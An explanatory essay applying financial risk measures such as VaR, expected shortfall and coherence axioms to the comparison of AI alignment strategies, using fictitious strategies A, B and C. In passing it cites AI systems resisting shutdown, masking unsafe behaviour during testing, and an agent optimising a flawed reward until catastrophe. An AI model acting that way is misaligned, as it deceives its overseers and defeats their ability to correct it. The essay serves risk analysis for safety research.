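# Which risk measure should be used to compare AI alignment strategies whose failures are rare and catastrophic?

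## What does it mean to compare alignment strategies by their risk?

A risk measure turns a range of possible losses, each with its own probability, into one number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to keep against bad years. AI developers face a similar problem when they choose among methods for making a system act as they intend. No method is sure to work, and with very capable systems the failures that researchers fear most are rare, enormous and impossible to undo. Comparing the safety of these methods means weighing a small chance of catastrophe against everyday losses, and standard risk measures differ in how they weigh the two.

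### Alignment strategies and how they fail

An alignment strategy is a method, or a package of methods, meant to make an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine seven such techniques. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements and then train the first to give answers that the second scores highly. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that go with a concept such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Scientist AI is a more radical proposal to build a system that only explains observations and answers questions, rather than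 one that pursues goals.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the leading companies still lack a clear way to train models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Dung and Mai hold that every alignment technique has failure modes, meaning conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

Alignment failures can cause slight or very great damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and its examples range from giving false information to resisting shutdown. At the extreme, the threat models in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) include an irreversible loss of human control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites work that measures loss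 of control by both its severity and its persistence, so a single figure for the loss has to combine the two.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a utility company that has a coding agent look after the software that runs an energy grid. The agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests, which is roughly but not exactly what the company wants. An incompetent agent does little harm, since it would need considerable skill even to get one change to the code accepted. But the paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed, slightly wrong objective brings about a catastrophe.

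A strategy also involves some loss when it works. Dung and Mai call the loss from making a system safe, which is often a loss of performance, a "safety tax". So each strategy brings an ordinary loss nearly all the time and some chance of a much larger one.

### Three strategies

Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, count losses as positive numbers and gains as negative ones. On that convention a larger number is always worse. Take three strategies, with zero standing for a system that works as intended at no extra cost:

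| Strategy | Usual outcome | Bad outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loss of 100 (99.9%) | loss of 1,000,000 (0.1%) | about 1,100 |
| B | loss of 10 (99.6%) | loss of 1,000,000 (0.4%) | about 4,010 |
| C | no loss (90%) | loss of 20,000 (10%) | 2,000 |

All these figures are fictitious and the unit is arbitrary. A is careful but incurs some loss even on an ordinary day. B loses almost nothing on an ordinary day but is four times as likely to cause the same catastrophe. C goes wrong in one case out of ten, but its damage is capped well below catastrophe. The large loss in A and B is close to the simplest case, an all-or-nothing catastrophe in which a fixed huge loss L occurs with probability p and nothing is lost otherwise.

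Strategies can sometimes be ranked without reducing each to a single number. One strategy stochastically dominates another if it has no greater chance of exceeding any level of loss and a smaller chance of exceeding at least one. Anyone who prefers small losses to large ones should then choose it. No strategy in the table dominates another. A loss above 50 is certain under A and has a 0.4% chance under B, which favours B, but a loss above 1,000 has a 0.1% chance under A and a 0.4% chance under B, which favours A. C is the most likely of the three to produce a loss above 10,000 and the only one that cannot produce a loss above 20,000. In most pairs of real strategies, neither will probably dominate, because reducing the chance of catastrophe usually makes everyday performance worse. Ranking such pairs requires a rule for trading one part of the loss distribution against another.

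### The measures

Let X be the loss and P a probability. The confidence level α, such as 99%, separates ordinary outcomes from the tail, which is the worst 1 − α of cases.

- **Mean, or expected loss:** E[X] = the sum of each possible loss times its probability. Every outcome counts in proportion to how likely it is.
- **Variance:** Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]. This is the average squared distance from the mean, above it as well as below.
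- **Value-at-Risk (VaR):** VaR_α(X) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ α. With probability at least α, the loss is no larger than this.
- **Expected shortfall (ES),** also called conditional value-at-risk: ES_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) times the integral of VaR_u(X) over u from α to 1. This is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of cases.
- **Tail index:** the exponent a when P(X > x) behaves like x^(−a) for large x. The smaller a is, the more slowly the chance of an extreme loss dies away.
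- **Stochastic dominance:** X dominates Y if P(X > x) ≤ P(Y > x) for every x, with a strict inequality for some x. X is then the better option on any reading of "smaller losses are better".

The mean, variance, VaR and ES each give a number for ranking strategies. They are also law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probabilities of the losses, not on which events cause the losses. The tail index instead describes the shape of a distribution. A tail that falls off like a power of x is called a fat tail, and rare events in it can dominate the total. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives thresholds for the standard example, the Pareto distribution, whose variance is infinite at a tail index of 2 or below and whose mean is also infinite at 1 or below. Strategies A, B and C have no tail index because their losses cannot exceed a fixed value.

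Textbooks often describe ES as the average of all losses at or beyond VaR, which is correct for a smooth distribution. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) points out that the various definitions of ES can give different values when the distribution has jumps, and that one of them is coherent (it meets four consistency conditions) for any distribution. The integral above is that definition. The choice matters for A, B and C because their distributions consist entirely of jumps.

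A decision-maker can also combine several of these numbers. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating an AI system's decision rule across many possible futures and admitting the rule only if its estimated probability of breaking a constraint and its estimated ES are both below limits set by an institution. The remaining rules are then ranked by expected utility. This avoids putting everything on one scale, but the institution still has to choose the limits, and a strategy just inside a limit can rank above a far safer one.

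### Average performance and expected loss

Most evaluation in machine learning reports an average, such as accuracy on a benchmark or mean reward. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that an average is a poor summary for alignment. A success rate of 99.9% is excellent in most of machine learning, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe. The distribution of harms may have a fat tail, tests sample that tail thinly, and a model may mask unsafe behaviour during testing, so a good average reveals little about the cases that matter. Navaie compares this with aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but does not apply that figure to alignment, because alignment has no base rates and no stable system from which to calculate one.

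The argument holds for success rates. A succeeds 99.9% of the time, B 99.6% and C 90%, which makes C look much the worst and hides nearly all the difference between A and B. Expected loss is also an average, but it weights each failure by its size, so B comes out worst instead of C. The catastrophe contributes 1,000 of A's expected loss of about 1,100. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues more broadly that maximising expected utility itself often obscures improbable, high-stakes risks. If the probabilities and losses are right, expected loss does include the catastrophe, but it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A certain loss of 1,100 has practically the same mean as strategy A, and whether the two deserve the same rank is disputed.

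Navaie also ran a pilot study of how alignment researchers report their own results, coding ten papers for five practices. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results (40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 69%). Nine discussed residual risk or limitations in some substantive way. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim (0%, with an interval from 0 to 28%). The registered plan calls for at least thirty papers and two coders, but the only coder in the pilot was Navaie, whose own argument the results support. The 40% is also less reliable than its interval suggests. Worst-case reporting appeared in all four papers on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and robustness, and in none of the six on human feedback or interpretability, so the overall figure mostly reflects how many papers of each sort were sampled. The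 difference between the two groups is more informative. It fits the idea that researchers who work on training methods seldom report worst-case results, though six papers are too few to give more than a hint.

### Three choices about the loss scale

Each formula takes numerical losses as input. Assigning those numbers requires deciding where zero lies, whether losses have an upper limit, and whether human extinction is the worst outcome. Any of these decisions can matter as much as the choice between VaR and ES.

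The choice of zero point determines what counts as harm, and so whether a strategy is worth using at all. It doesn't affect how mean, variance, VaR or ES rank the strategies, because moving zero adds the same constant to every loss. In the table, zero is the loss from a system that works perfectly. Suppose that deploying no system would forgo benefits worth 3,000. Measured against that baseline, A has an expected gain of 1,900, C an expected gain of 1,000, and B an expected loss of about 1,010, so on expected loss B is worse than doing nothing. The statement that B is "3.6 times as risky as A" is true on the table's scale but has no meaning on this one, because A's expected loss is negative.

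Much theoretical work measures an AI agent against the best possible performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that an agent can fall short of the best and still do a great deal of good, so distance from the optimum does not separate merely imperfect agents from harmful ones. Other work uses the worst possible performance, which is what a knowledgeable and malicious agent would achieve. But the main worry is an agent that does damage while pursuing some other goal, rather than a malicious one. People who cut down a rainforest, for example, harm the animals in it without aiming to hurt them.

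In place of these they define two reference values. The *baseline value* is the expected value of the future if no agent is deployed. Anything below it is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it, so a second point has to fix the scale. That is the *orthogonal value*: the expected value of a course of events that is statistically independent of human preferences and has the simplest possible probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

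V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

At η = 1 the agent has undone everything that separates the present world from one with no relation to what people want.

They work out a small example, a 48-by-48 grid with one randomly placed spot that the designer likes and another that the designer dislikes. A path that ignores both earns zero on average, so the orthogonal value is 0. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good position that earlier human effort has already reached and 3.7 from the improvement expected if people carry on. Their second example is a Minecraft world where a player has spent a long time building a city. The simplest distributions there fill the world with random blocks or only air, and both destroy the city. This argument is informal, and they acknowledge that it depends somewhat on the programming language, since one could contrive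 a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, based the lower reference point on a capable agent optimising an unrelated goal. They dropped that version because it depended on guesses about what such an agent would do.

The two reference values make a sensible scale for outcomes, but the definition is less suitable for testing a whole strategy because V is an expected value. If the baseline is a loss of 3,000, as before, and the orthogonal value is a loss of 1,000,000, then strategy B, with its 0.4% chance of losing everything, is catastrophic only to the degree η = 0.001, and strategy A is not harmful at all. Anyone interested in the tail has to apply the scale to single outcomes and then choose a risk measure.

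The second decision is whether losses can grow without limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they cannot. In its simplest model, the value of an outcome lies between 0, the worst imaginable, and 1, the best. Rescaling a bounded range to fit between 0 and 1 is harmless, because dividing every loss by the same number changes no ranking. The assumption that matters is that a bound exists, which guarantees that means and variances are finite. Chen and Wang discuss the same assumption in finance, where the total amount of money in the world is limited. They still defend unbounded models, because these often fit the data on large losses better and because cutting off the tail can give unstable or misleading answers.

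For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, the expected loss is p times L, but somebody has to pick L, and no amount of testing would settle which value is right. If the catastrophe in the table were half as large, B would have an expected loss of 2,010, practically tied with C's 2,000. If L were 400,000, B's expected loss would be about 1,610, clearly better than C's.

Whether extinction is the worst outcome depends on which states of the world are included in the comparison. Cross and colleagues call an agent's goals catastrophic in the full sense if, as the agent's power to optimise grows, expected human value falls to that of the worst possible state. In their example of a railway junction with four possible settings, the worst state is a collision between two trains. If extinction is the worst state included, it is the catastrophe, but if worlds of lasting, deliberate suffering are also included,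 extinction ranks somewhere above the worst. Marklund and colleagues allow for such worlds. Their Minecraft designer has a phobia of spiders and would rather have no city than one in which every building resembles a giant spider, so the worst case is far below the orthogonal value. They do not say where extinction belongs, but a world that has lost everything people value, without anything in it having been aimed against them, seems close to the orthogonal value.

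A small probability of a worse outcome can change the ranking. Suppose that one in a hundred of A's catastrophes causes a loss of 100,000,000 instead of 1,000,000. The chance that A fails is still 0.1%, but its expected loss rises from about 1,100 to about 2,090, and A drops behind C.

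## Which axioms define a coherent risk measure, and do they fit losses that cannot be undone?

Once every outcome has a number, the choice of formula is still wide open. One way to narrow it is to write down conditions that a sensible measure should meet and see which formulas survive. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, put forward four such conditions for financial risk and gave the name "coherent" to any measure that meets them all. Write ρ(X) for the risk of a loss X. With losses as positive numbers, the conditions are:

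- **Monotonicity:** if X ≤ Y in every possible outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The axioms address the specific problem of how much capital a firm must hold before a supervisor will accept its position. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) starts from the set of positions the supervisor accepts. The risk of a loss X is then the smallest amount m for which X − m, the loss after the firm has set m aside, belongs to that set.

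Each condition has a simple motive if the risk measure is read as a capital requirement. A firm whose losses never exceed its rival's should not have to hold more capital. A firm that has already set aside 10 needs 10 less. Without subadditivity, two businesses could need more capital together than apart, and a firm could shrink its requirement by splitting in two. The usual argument for positive homogeneity is that subadditivity already means a doubled position needs at most double the capital, and that it should not need less than double because a very large position is hard to sell in a hurry.

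AI developers do not hold capital against extinction, so the conditions need a different justification. Monotonicity is easy to justify, because if one strategy does at least as well as another whatever happens, nobody has a reason to call it riskier. Some popular formulas still violate this condition. Rockafellar (2007) points out in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that one of them is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). With a multiple of one, a catastrophe of size L that has a 90% chance of happening scores 1.2L, from a mean of 0.9L and a standard deviation of 0.3L, while a catastrophe that is certain to happen scores only L.

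### What is left of translation invariance

The financial interpretation of translation invariance assumes that a reserve keeps its value when the loss arrives. *Capital requirements with defaultable securities* (2012) explains that the standard theory assumes the reserve asset's payoff stays above some fixed positive level, which excludes bonds whose issuer may default. *Beyond cash-additive risk measures* (2012) calls for a theory that covers such assets too. Extinction is the extreme case, because anything a developer had set aside to cover it would be worthless. An insurance fund could pay for strategy C's loss of 20,000, but no fund could pay for the catastrophe in A and B if that catastrophe is human extinction.

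Translation invariance still holds without the reserve, but it has a different meaning. Rockafellar's version of the axioms does not involve capital and requires that a guaranteed loss of c has risk c. Together with subadditivity, this implies translation invariance. Subadditivity gives ρ(X + c) ≤ ρ(X) + c. Since X is the sum of X + c and −c, it also gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(X + c) − c. Therefore ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.

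On this reading, ρ(X) is a certainty equivalent, the certain loss that the evaluator considers just as bad as X. Translation invariance then means that adding the same cost to every outcome of two strategies does not change which is riskier. That seems right for alignment. As a precedent outside finance, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that measures of risk for robots should satisfy a set of axioms, and they characterise the measures that do.

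The fit is still not perfect. If extinction is the largest loss on the scale, an everyday cost cannot be added to it. Strategy A, which loses 100 on an ordinary day, therefore loses 1,000,000 in a catastrophe rather than 1,000,100. The difference changes A's expected loss by a negligible 0.1, and would matter only if everyday costs approached the size of the catastrophe.

Anyone who still finds the condition too strong can use an index of riskiness, described by Föllmer and Weber, that does not require it. The index is the reciprocal of the largest factor by which a position could grow and remain acceptable. A developer deciding how widely to deploy a system might find this more natural than a capital requirement, provided that the possible damage grows with the deployment.

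### Does doubling every loss double the risk?

Positive homogeneity has drawn the most criticism within finance. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, argue that risk can grow faster than the size of a position, for instance because a large holding is hard to sell. They replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with one weaker condition, convexity:

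ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for any λ between 0 and 1.

A convex risk measure is one that satisfies convexity, monotonicity and translation invariance. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002) arrived at such measures independently in *Putting order in risk measures*. Every coherent measure is convex, but some convex measures are not coherent.

Föllmer and Weber object that under a coherent measure, an acceptable position stays acceptable however much one multiplies it. Suppose again that deploying no system forgoes benefits worth 3,000, and measure A against that baseline. A then gains 2,900 in 99.9% of cases and loses 997,000 in the rest. Its expected loss is −1,900, so a supervisor who uses expected loss, which is a coherent measure, would accept it. The same supervisor would have to accept a version a thousand times larger, with a likely gain of 2.9 million and a possible loss of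 997 million.

Investors can exploit this to raise their expected return without breaching the limit, by scaling up a position whose measured risk is zero or less. According to *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022), regulators who use a positively homogeneous measure cannot rule this out in advance unless the measure is as conservative as one that considers only the worst case.

The entropic risk measure is a standard example of a convex measure that is not coherent. In the loss convention it is

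ρ(X) = (1/γ) log E[e^(γX)],

where a larger γ means more caution. As γ approaches zero the measure approaches the expected loss, and as γ grows without limit it approaches the worst case. Set γ to 0.00001 and consider a 0.1% chance of losing 500,000. The risk comes to about 13,750. Double the loss to 1,000,000 and the risk rises to about 313,700, nearly 23 times as much.

Whether alignment needs this extra sensitivity depends on what the losses measure. If they measure deaths or money, the critics have a strong case, because losing everyone may be far more than twice as bad as losing half, since the surviving half could rebuild. But if the loss already measures how bad the outcome is, the number for extinction should include that difference, and an entropic measure would count it twice. The remaining disagreement is about whether to be cautious even when the scale correctly reflects how bad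 each outcome is.

Positive homogeneity also has a practical advantage, because it keeps the choice of unit from affecting the ranking. With γ at 0.000001, the entropic measure gives A about 1,820 and C about 2,020, so A ranks as safer. If every loss is multiplied by ten and γ stays the same, A comes to about 3.1 million and C to about 22,000, which reverses the ranking. An evaluator can avoid the reversal by adjusting γ to the unit, but still has to know the right γ for the original unit. Banks can look to their balance sheets for guidance. Extinction has no obvious reference amount, which seems a good reason to keep positive homogeneity when ranking strategies.

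### Losses that add up

Subadditivity concerns the sum of two losses, so it matters when a developer runs several systems that can each do separate damage, but not in a simple choice between A and B. VaR can violate subadditivity, which is one of the main complaints against VaR. The condition does not cover safeguards that must all fail before any harm occurs, because their individual failures are not separate losses that can be added together.

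Extinction can happen only once. If two deployments could each cause it, with a loss of L, their joint loss is L even when both fail, not 2L. If X and Y are the losses from the two deployments, the joint loss never exceeds X + Y, so its risk is at most ρ(X + Y) by monotonicity, which is at most ρ(X) + ρ(Y) by subadditivity. An evaluator can therefore use the sum of the separate risks as an upper bound on the joint risk.

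The idea behind convexity, that diversification is prudent, applies less well here. An investor who splits her money equally between two firms loses half of it if one fails, but a developer who splits the work equally between two AI systems may lose everything if either fails. If the systems have independent 0.1% and 0.4% chances of catastrophic failure, the probability of catastrophe is about 0.5%, which is worse than relying on either system alone, unless halving the work also makes each system safer. This doesn't contradict convexity, because convexity is about averages of losses, and dividing the work doesn't average an extinction risk.

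### Coherent measures as worst-case expectations

Coherent measures have another description that makes no mention of the four axioms. Choose a set of probability distributions, work out the expected loss under each, and take the highest:

ρ(X) = the supremum of E_Q[X] over all Q in the set.

Any measure of this form, called the dual representation, is coherent. The expected loss under a single distribution satisfies all four conditions, and taking the highest expected loss over several distributions preserves the first three. The fourth, subadditivity, also holds because the distribution that is worst for X + Y need not be the worst for X or for Y separately.

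The converse, that every coherent measure has this form, is harder to prove. Föllmer and Schied prove it for convex measures with a geometric argument, and the coherent case is a little simpler. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, so a position is a list of losses, one per outcome. The acceptable positions (those with risk of zero or less) form a closed convex set, and any positive multiple of an acceptable position is also acceptable.

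For any m below ρ(X), the position X − m is not acceptable, so a flat surface separates it from the acceptable set. The direction of that surface gives each outcome a weight. No weight can be negative, because a larger gain in one outcome never makes an acceptable position unacceptable. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights form a probability distribution Q. Every acceptable position has an expected loss of zero or less under Q, but X − m has a positive expected loss, so E_Q[X] is greater than m.

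Let the set contain every distribution under which all acceptable positions have an expected loss of zero or less. By the argument, the highest expected loss over the set is at least ρ(X). It cannot be higher, because X − ρ(X) is acceptable. For a general convex measure, the formula subtracts from each expected loss a penalty that depends on the distribution Q. Distributions that seem less plausible can then carry a larger penalty instead of being either included or excluded.

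The set for the expected loss contains one distribution, and the set for the worst-case measure contains all of them. The set for ES lies between the two and, as Föllmer and Weber state, consists of the distributions that multiply no event's probability by more than 1/(1 − α). At a confidence level of 99%, that limit is 100.

For strategy A, the worst distribution within that limit raises the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% and leaves a 90% chance of the ordinary loss of 100. Its ES is therefore 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 100,090. For strategy C, a tenfold increase in probability, which is within the limit, makes the loss of 20,000 certain, so its ES is 20,000.

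Föllmer and Weber describe the distributions in such a set as plausible models. ES at 99% can then be read as the attitude of someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% but allows that it could be up to 100 times as high. This reading is attractive when failures are too rare to have been observed, but the factor of 100 comes from the choice of α, not from evidence about how far off the estimate could be. Any failure with zero probability in the original model also has zero probability under every distribution in the set, so ES gives no protection against a failure mode that nobody has thought of.

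An evaluator who accepts this reading can choose the set of probabilities directly. Suppose that, based on tests and arguments, the evaluator puts A's chance of catastrophe between 0.05% and 0.5%, and B's between 0.3% and 0.45%. The highest expected loss is about 5,100 for A and 4,510 for B, so B is safer by this coherent measure, even though the best estimate for A is lower. The measure isn't law-invariant, because it depends on how much is known about each strategy as well as on the estimated probabilities.

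### When all catastrophes are the same size

Much of the dispute over risk measures disappears in the simplest case. Suppose two strategies each cause either a catastrophic loss of size L or no loss, and the probability of catastrophe is p for one and q for the other, where p is less than q. Then no monotone, law-invariant measure can rank the strategy with probability q as safer.

To prove it, let U be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let X be L when U is below p and zero otherwise, and let Y be L when U is below q and zero otherwise. Y equals L whenever X does, so X ≤ Y in every case, and monotonicity gives ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). The two strategies' losses have the same distributions as X and Y, so by law invariance they have the same risks, whatever causes the failures. The proof does not use translation invariance, positive homogeneity, subadditivity or convexity.

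The same reasoning applies to any pair of strategies in which one stochastically dominates the other. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a version of monotonicity based on stochastic dominance can replace the outcome-by-outcome version in its results.

So if extinction is the only loss that counts, and every extinction counts the same, arguing about VaR, ES and expected loss is mostly a waste of time, and the effort should go into estimating the probabilities. The measures can rank strategies differently only when something in this simple case changes.

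The result allows ties. VaR at 99% is zero for every p up to 1%, and the worst-case measure is L for every p above zero, so each gives the same value for a 0.1% chance as for a 0.4% chance. Ordinary losses can also determine the ranking. A and B risk the same catastrophe, which is a quarter as likely under A, but VaR at 99% is 100 for A and 10 for B, so B ranks as less risky. When the large losses differ in size, even two coherent measures can disagree. A has a lower expected loss than C but a higher ES at 99%.

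With several deployments, the total loss depends on whether they fail together. If p is the chance of failure per year or per use, how long each strategy runs also matters. The value of p may also be uncertain, as in the example where A's range was wider than B's.

### The axiomatic case for expected shortfall

Coherence leaves a large field, from the expected loss to the worst case. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, found axioms that single out ES. They keep monotonicity and law invariance and add two others:

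- **Prudence:** if a series of approximations converges to the true loss, their risk must not converge to anything below the true risk.
- **No reward for concentration:** there is some stress event, such as a financial crisis, for which ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) whenever X and Y both take their largest values in that event.

The theorem covers losses with a finite mean and sets the scale so that a sure loss of 1 has risk 1. Under these conditions, the measures that satisfy all four axioms are exactly the ES measures, one for each confidence level between 0 and 1, where the level is 1 minus the probability of the stress event. Subadditivity follows from these assumptions and need not be assumed separately. The finite mean is essential because, if losses without one are included, the only measure that satisfies the axioms assigns zero to every loss.

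VaR satisfies every axiom except no reward for concentration. Wang and Zitikis accept that the case for ES therefore depends on that axiom, which they designed for calculating bank capital. It is meant to ensure that a bank whose holdings all collapse in the same crisis gets no reduction in required capital for owning several of them.

Han and colleagues point out that the axiom does not apply when no one intends to add the risk values together, as in a rating or a ranking. They replace it with concentration aversion, which only compares totals. Under this condition, for given distributions of X and Y, the total is riskiest when both have their worst outcomes in the stress event. Every measure that satisfies concentration aversion and law invariance is a function of ES and the mean. Adding monotonicity, translation invariance and prudence leaves only ES.

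A critic concerned with extinction should contest both versions. If two deployments each have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the total chance is 0.1% when they can only fail together and 0.2% when they never do. Concentrating the failures is safer here because a second failure adds no loss once the first has caused extinction. It counts as more dangerous under the axioms only because X + Y records a double failure as a loss of 2L. Aversion to concentration makes sense again for failures that society survives, such as several power grids going down at once.

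Prudence is the axiom that excludes the expected loss. Suppose a strategy brings a gain of k with probability 1/k and otherwise changes nothing. As k grows, the gain becomes rarer, and in the limit there is none. Prudence therefore requires the risk to approach zero or something higher, but the expected loss stays at −1. Anyone who thinks a minute chance of an enormous benefit should count in full will reject prudence for this reason.

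The example works only if gains are unlimited. If there is a best possible outcome, as on the scale where zero stands for a system that works perfectly at no extra cost, the expected loss satisfies prudence and the other three axioms. So does any weighted average of the expected loss and ES. The axioms therefore don't single out ES on such a scale, and choosing between ES and the expected loss requires an argument about how much extra weight the tail deserves.

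## Can variance or Value-at-Risk rank strategies whose failures are rare?

Variance and VaR are both older than the coherence axioms, and neither satisfies all four. Investors and banks still use both. The two measures rank strategies A, B and C in opposite orders.

### Variance

Mitra (2009), in *Risk Measures in Quantitative Finance*, traces variance as a measure of economic risk back to Irving Fisher in 1906, and credits Harry Markowitz with building the first consistent theory of investment on it. Markowitz's theory needs the expected return and the variance of each asset, and the covariance of each pair, a number that is positive when two returns tend to rise and fall together. If an investor puts a share w_i of her money into asset i, the variance of the whole portfolio is

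Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j σ_ij,

where σ_ij is the covariance of assets i and j, and σ_ii is the variance of asset i. With two independent assets that each have variance v, an equal split gives v/4 + v/4 = v/2. The investor has halved the variance, and if the two assets have the same expected return, she has given up none of it.

Variance is enough when losses follow a normal distribution, because the mean and standard deviation then determine the whole distribution. VaR at 99% is the mean plus about 2.33 standard deviations, and ES at 99% is the mean plus about 2.67. So if two strategies have the same mean loss, the one with the smaller variance also has the smaller VaR and ES.

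Losses from strategies with rare catastrophes are far from normally distributed. When a loss takes only two values, its standard deviation is the gap between them times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the larger one. This is about 31,600 for A, 63,100 for B and 6,000 for C. A's catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening, but a normal distribution with A's mean and standard deviation would put it about 32 standard deviations above the mean, with a chance of less than one in 10^200.

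Variance still puts the three in a defensible order, with C safest and B most dangerous. If a catastrophe causes a loss L with probability p and no loss otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p)L². For a given L, a less likely catastrophe therefore has a lower variance as long as p is below one half. Above one half, the variance falls as p rises and reaches zero when the catastrophe is certain, so variance is not usable without the mean. Squaring L also imposes a particular trade-off between the size of a loss and its probability. A strategy that loses 100,000 in one case out of ten has a standard deviation of 30,000, slightly less than A's, but its expected loss is 10,000 against A's 1,100. Someone may have good reasons to weigh large losses more than proportionally, but squaring them is mostly a mathematical convenience.

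The usual remedy is to score each option by its mean loss plus a multiple of its variance. The economist Karl Borch showed that such rules can lead an evaluator to reject an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. Suppose one system always costs 100. A second also costs 100, but has a 1% chance of producing a medical discovery worth 10,000. The second system's mean loss is 100 − 100 = 0, and its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000² = 990,000. With a multiple of 0.001, the first system scores 100 and the second 990. Lower scores are better, so an evaluator who follows the rule chooses the first system.

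A large enough possible gain lowers a system's score however small the multiple of the variance is. If the multiple is λ and the discovery is worth G with probability q, the second system scores worse whenever G is greater than 1/(λ(1 − q)), which is about 1,010 in the example.

### Counting only the bad surprises

Semivariance is the average squared distance of losses above a reference point, with losses below that point counted as zero, so unexpectedly good outcomes don't increase it. Investors use the same idea in the Sortino ratio, which Mitra describes as a portfolio's excess return divided by the standard deviation of only its below-average returns.

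The result depends on the reference point. If it is the mean, the second system in Borch's example has a semivariance of 9,900 and a score of 9.9, so the evaluator now accepts it. But if the discovery is worth 200,000, the mean loss falls to −1,900. The ordinary cost of 100, which occurs in 99% of cases, is then 2,000 above the mean and counts as a bad surprise. The score rises to about 2,060, and the evaluator rejects the system again. A fixed reference point, such as zero, avoids this. If one option never loses more than another, its losses also never exceed the fixed point by more, so its score cannot be higher.

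Using semivariance instead of variance changes almost nothing for A, B and C, because nearly all their variance already comes from the bad outcomes. The square roots of their semivariances around the mean are about 31,600, 63,000 and 5,700, which leaves their order unchanged.

Variance and semivariance are both infinite if the tail of losses is fat enough. If the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), where a is the tail index, the probability density falls like x^(−a−1). Multiplying by the squared loss gives x^(1−a), and the area under that curve is infinite when a is 2 or below. Neither measure can therefore rank two strategies with a tail index of 1.5, even if one is a thousand times as likely to produce a loss in the tail. Tails this fat occur in insurance. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2012), in *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity*, put the tail index of non-life insurance portfolios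 at around 1, and mention weather insurance, where heavy claims follow many years without a noticeable storm.

Capping losses makes the variance finite, but the cap then largely determines how large the variance is. With a tail index of 1.5, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the variance about ten times as large. An evaluator who doesn't know how bad the worst case is will have trouble using either variance.

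### Value-at-Risk

VaR is finite no matter how fat the tail is. According to Mitra, JP Morgan created it in 1994, apparently to express the whole bank's risk in one figure, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, based a capital requirement on it in 1995.

For the three strategies, the result depends heavily on the confidence level:

| Confidence level | VaR of A | VaR of B | VaR of C | Safest by VaR |
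|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 0 | C |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 20,000 | B |
| 99.7% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | A |
| 99.95% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | C |

At the 99% level used so far, VaR ranks strategy B first, even though it is the most likely to end in catastrophe. B's catastrophe has a 0.4% chance, and VaR at this level ignores the worst 1% of outcomes. B's VaR would still be 10 if that chance rose to 1% or the loss grew from a million to a trillion. Strategy C ranks last because its failures are common enough to affect its VaR.

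Raising the confidence level helps only within a narrow range. A has a lower VaR than B at levels above 99.6% and up to 99.9%. At lower levels B has the lower VaR, and at higher levels the two tie. To pick a level in that range, an evaluator must already know roughly how likely each catastrophe is, and could compare those probabilities directly instead.

VaR becomes more dangerous once people try to meet a target for it. Suppose a company approves only systems with a 99% VaR of at most 1,000. It rejects Strategy C, which has a 10% chance of losing 20,000 and therefore a VaR of 20,000. The engineers then suppress the minor faults that used to reveal problems early, and the risk becomes a 0.9% chance of losing 1,000,000. VaR drops to zero and the company approves the system, although its expected loss has risen from 2,000 to 9,000. A trader can do much the same by selling insurance against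 an event that has a 0.9% chance of happening each year. She keeps the premium in most years, and the payout is too rare to affect her 99% VaR.

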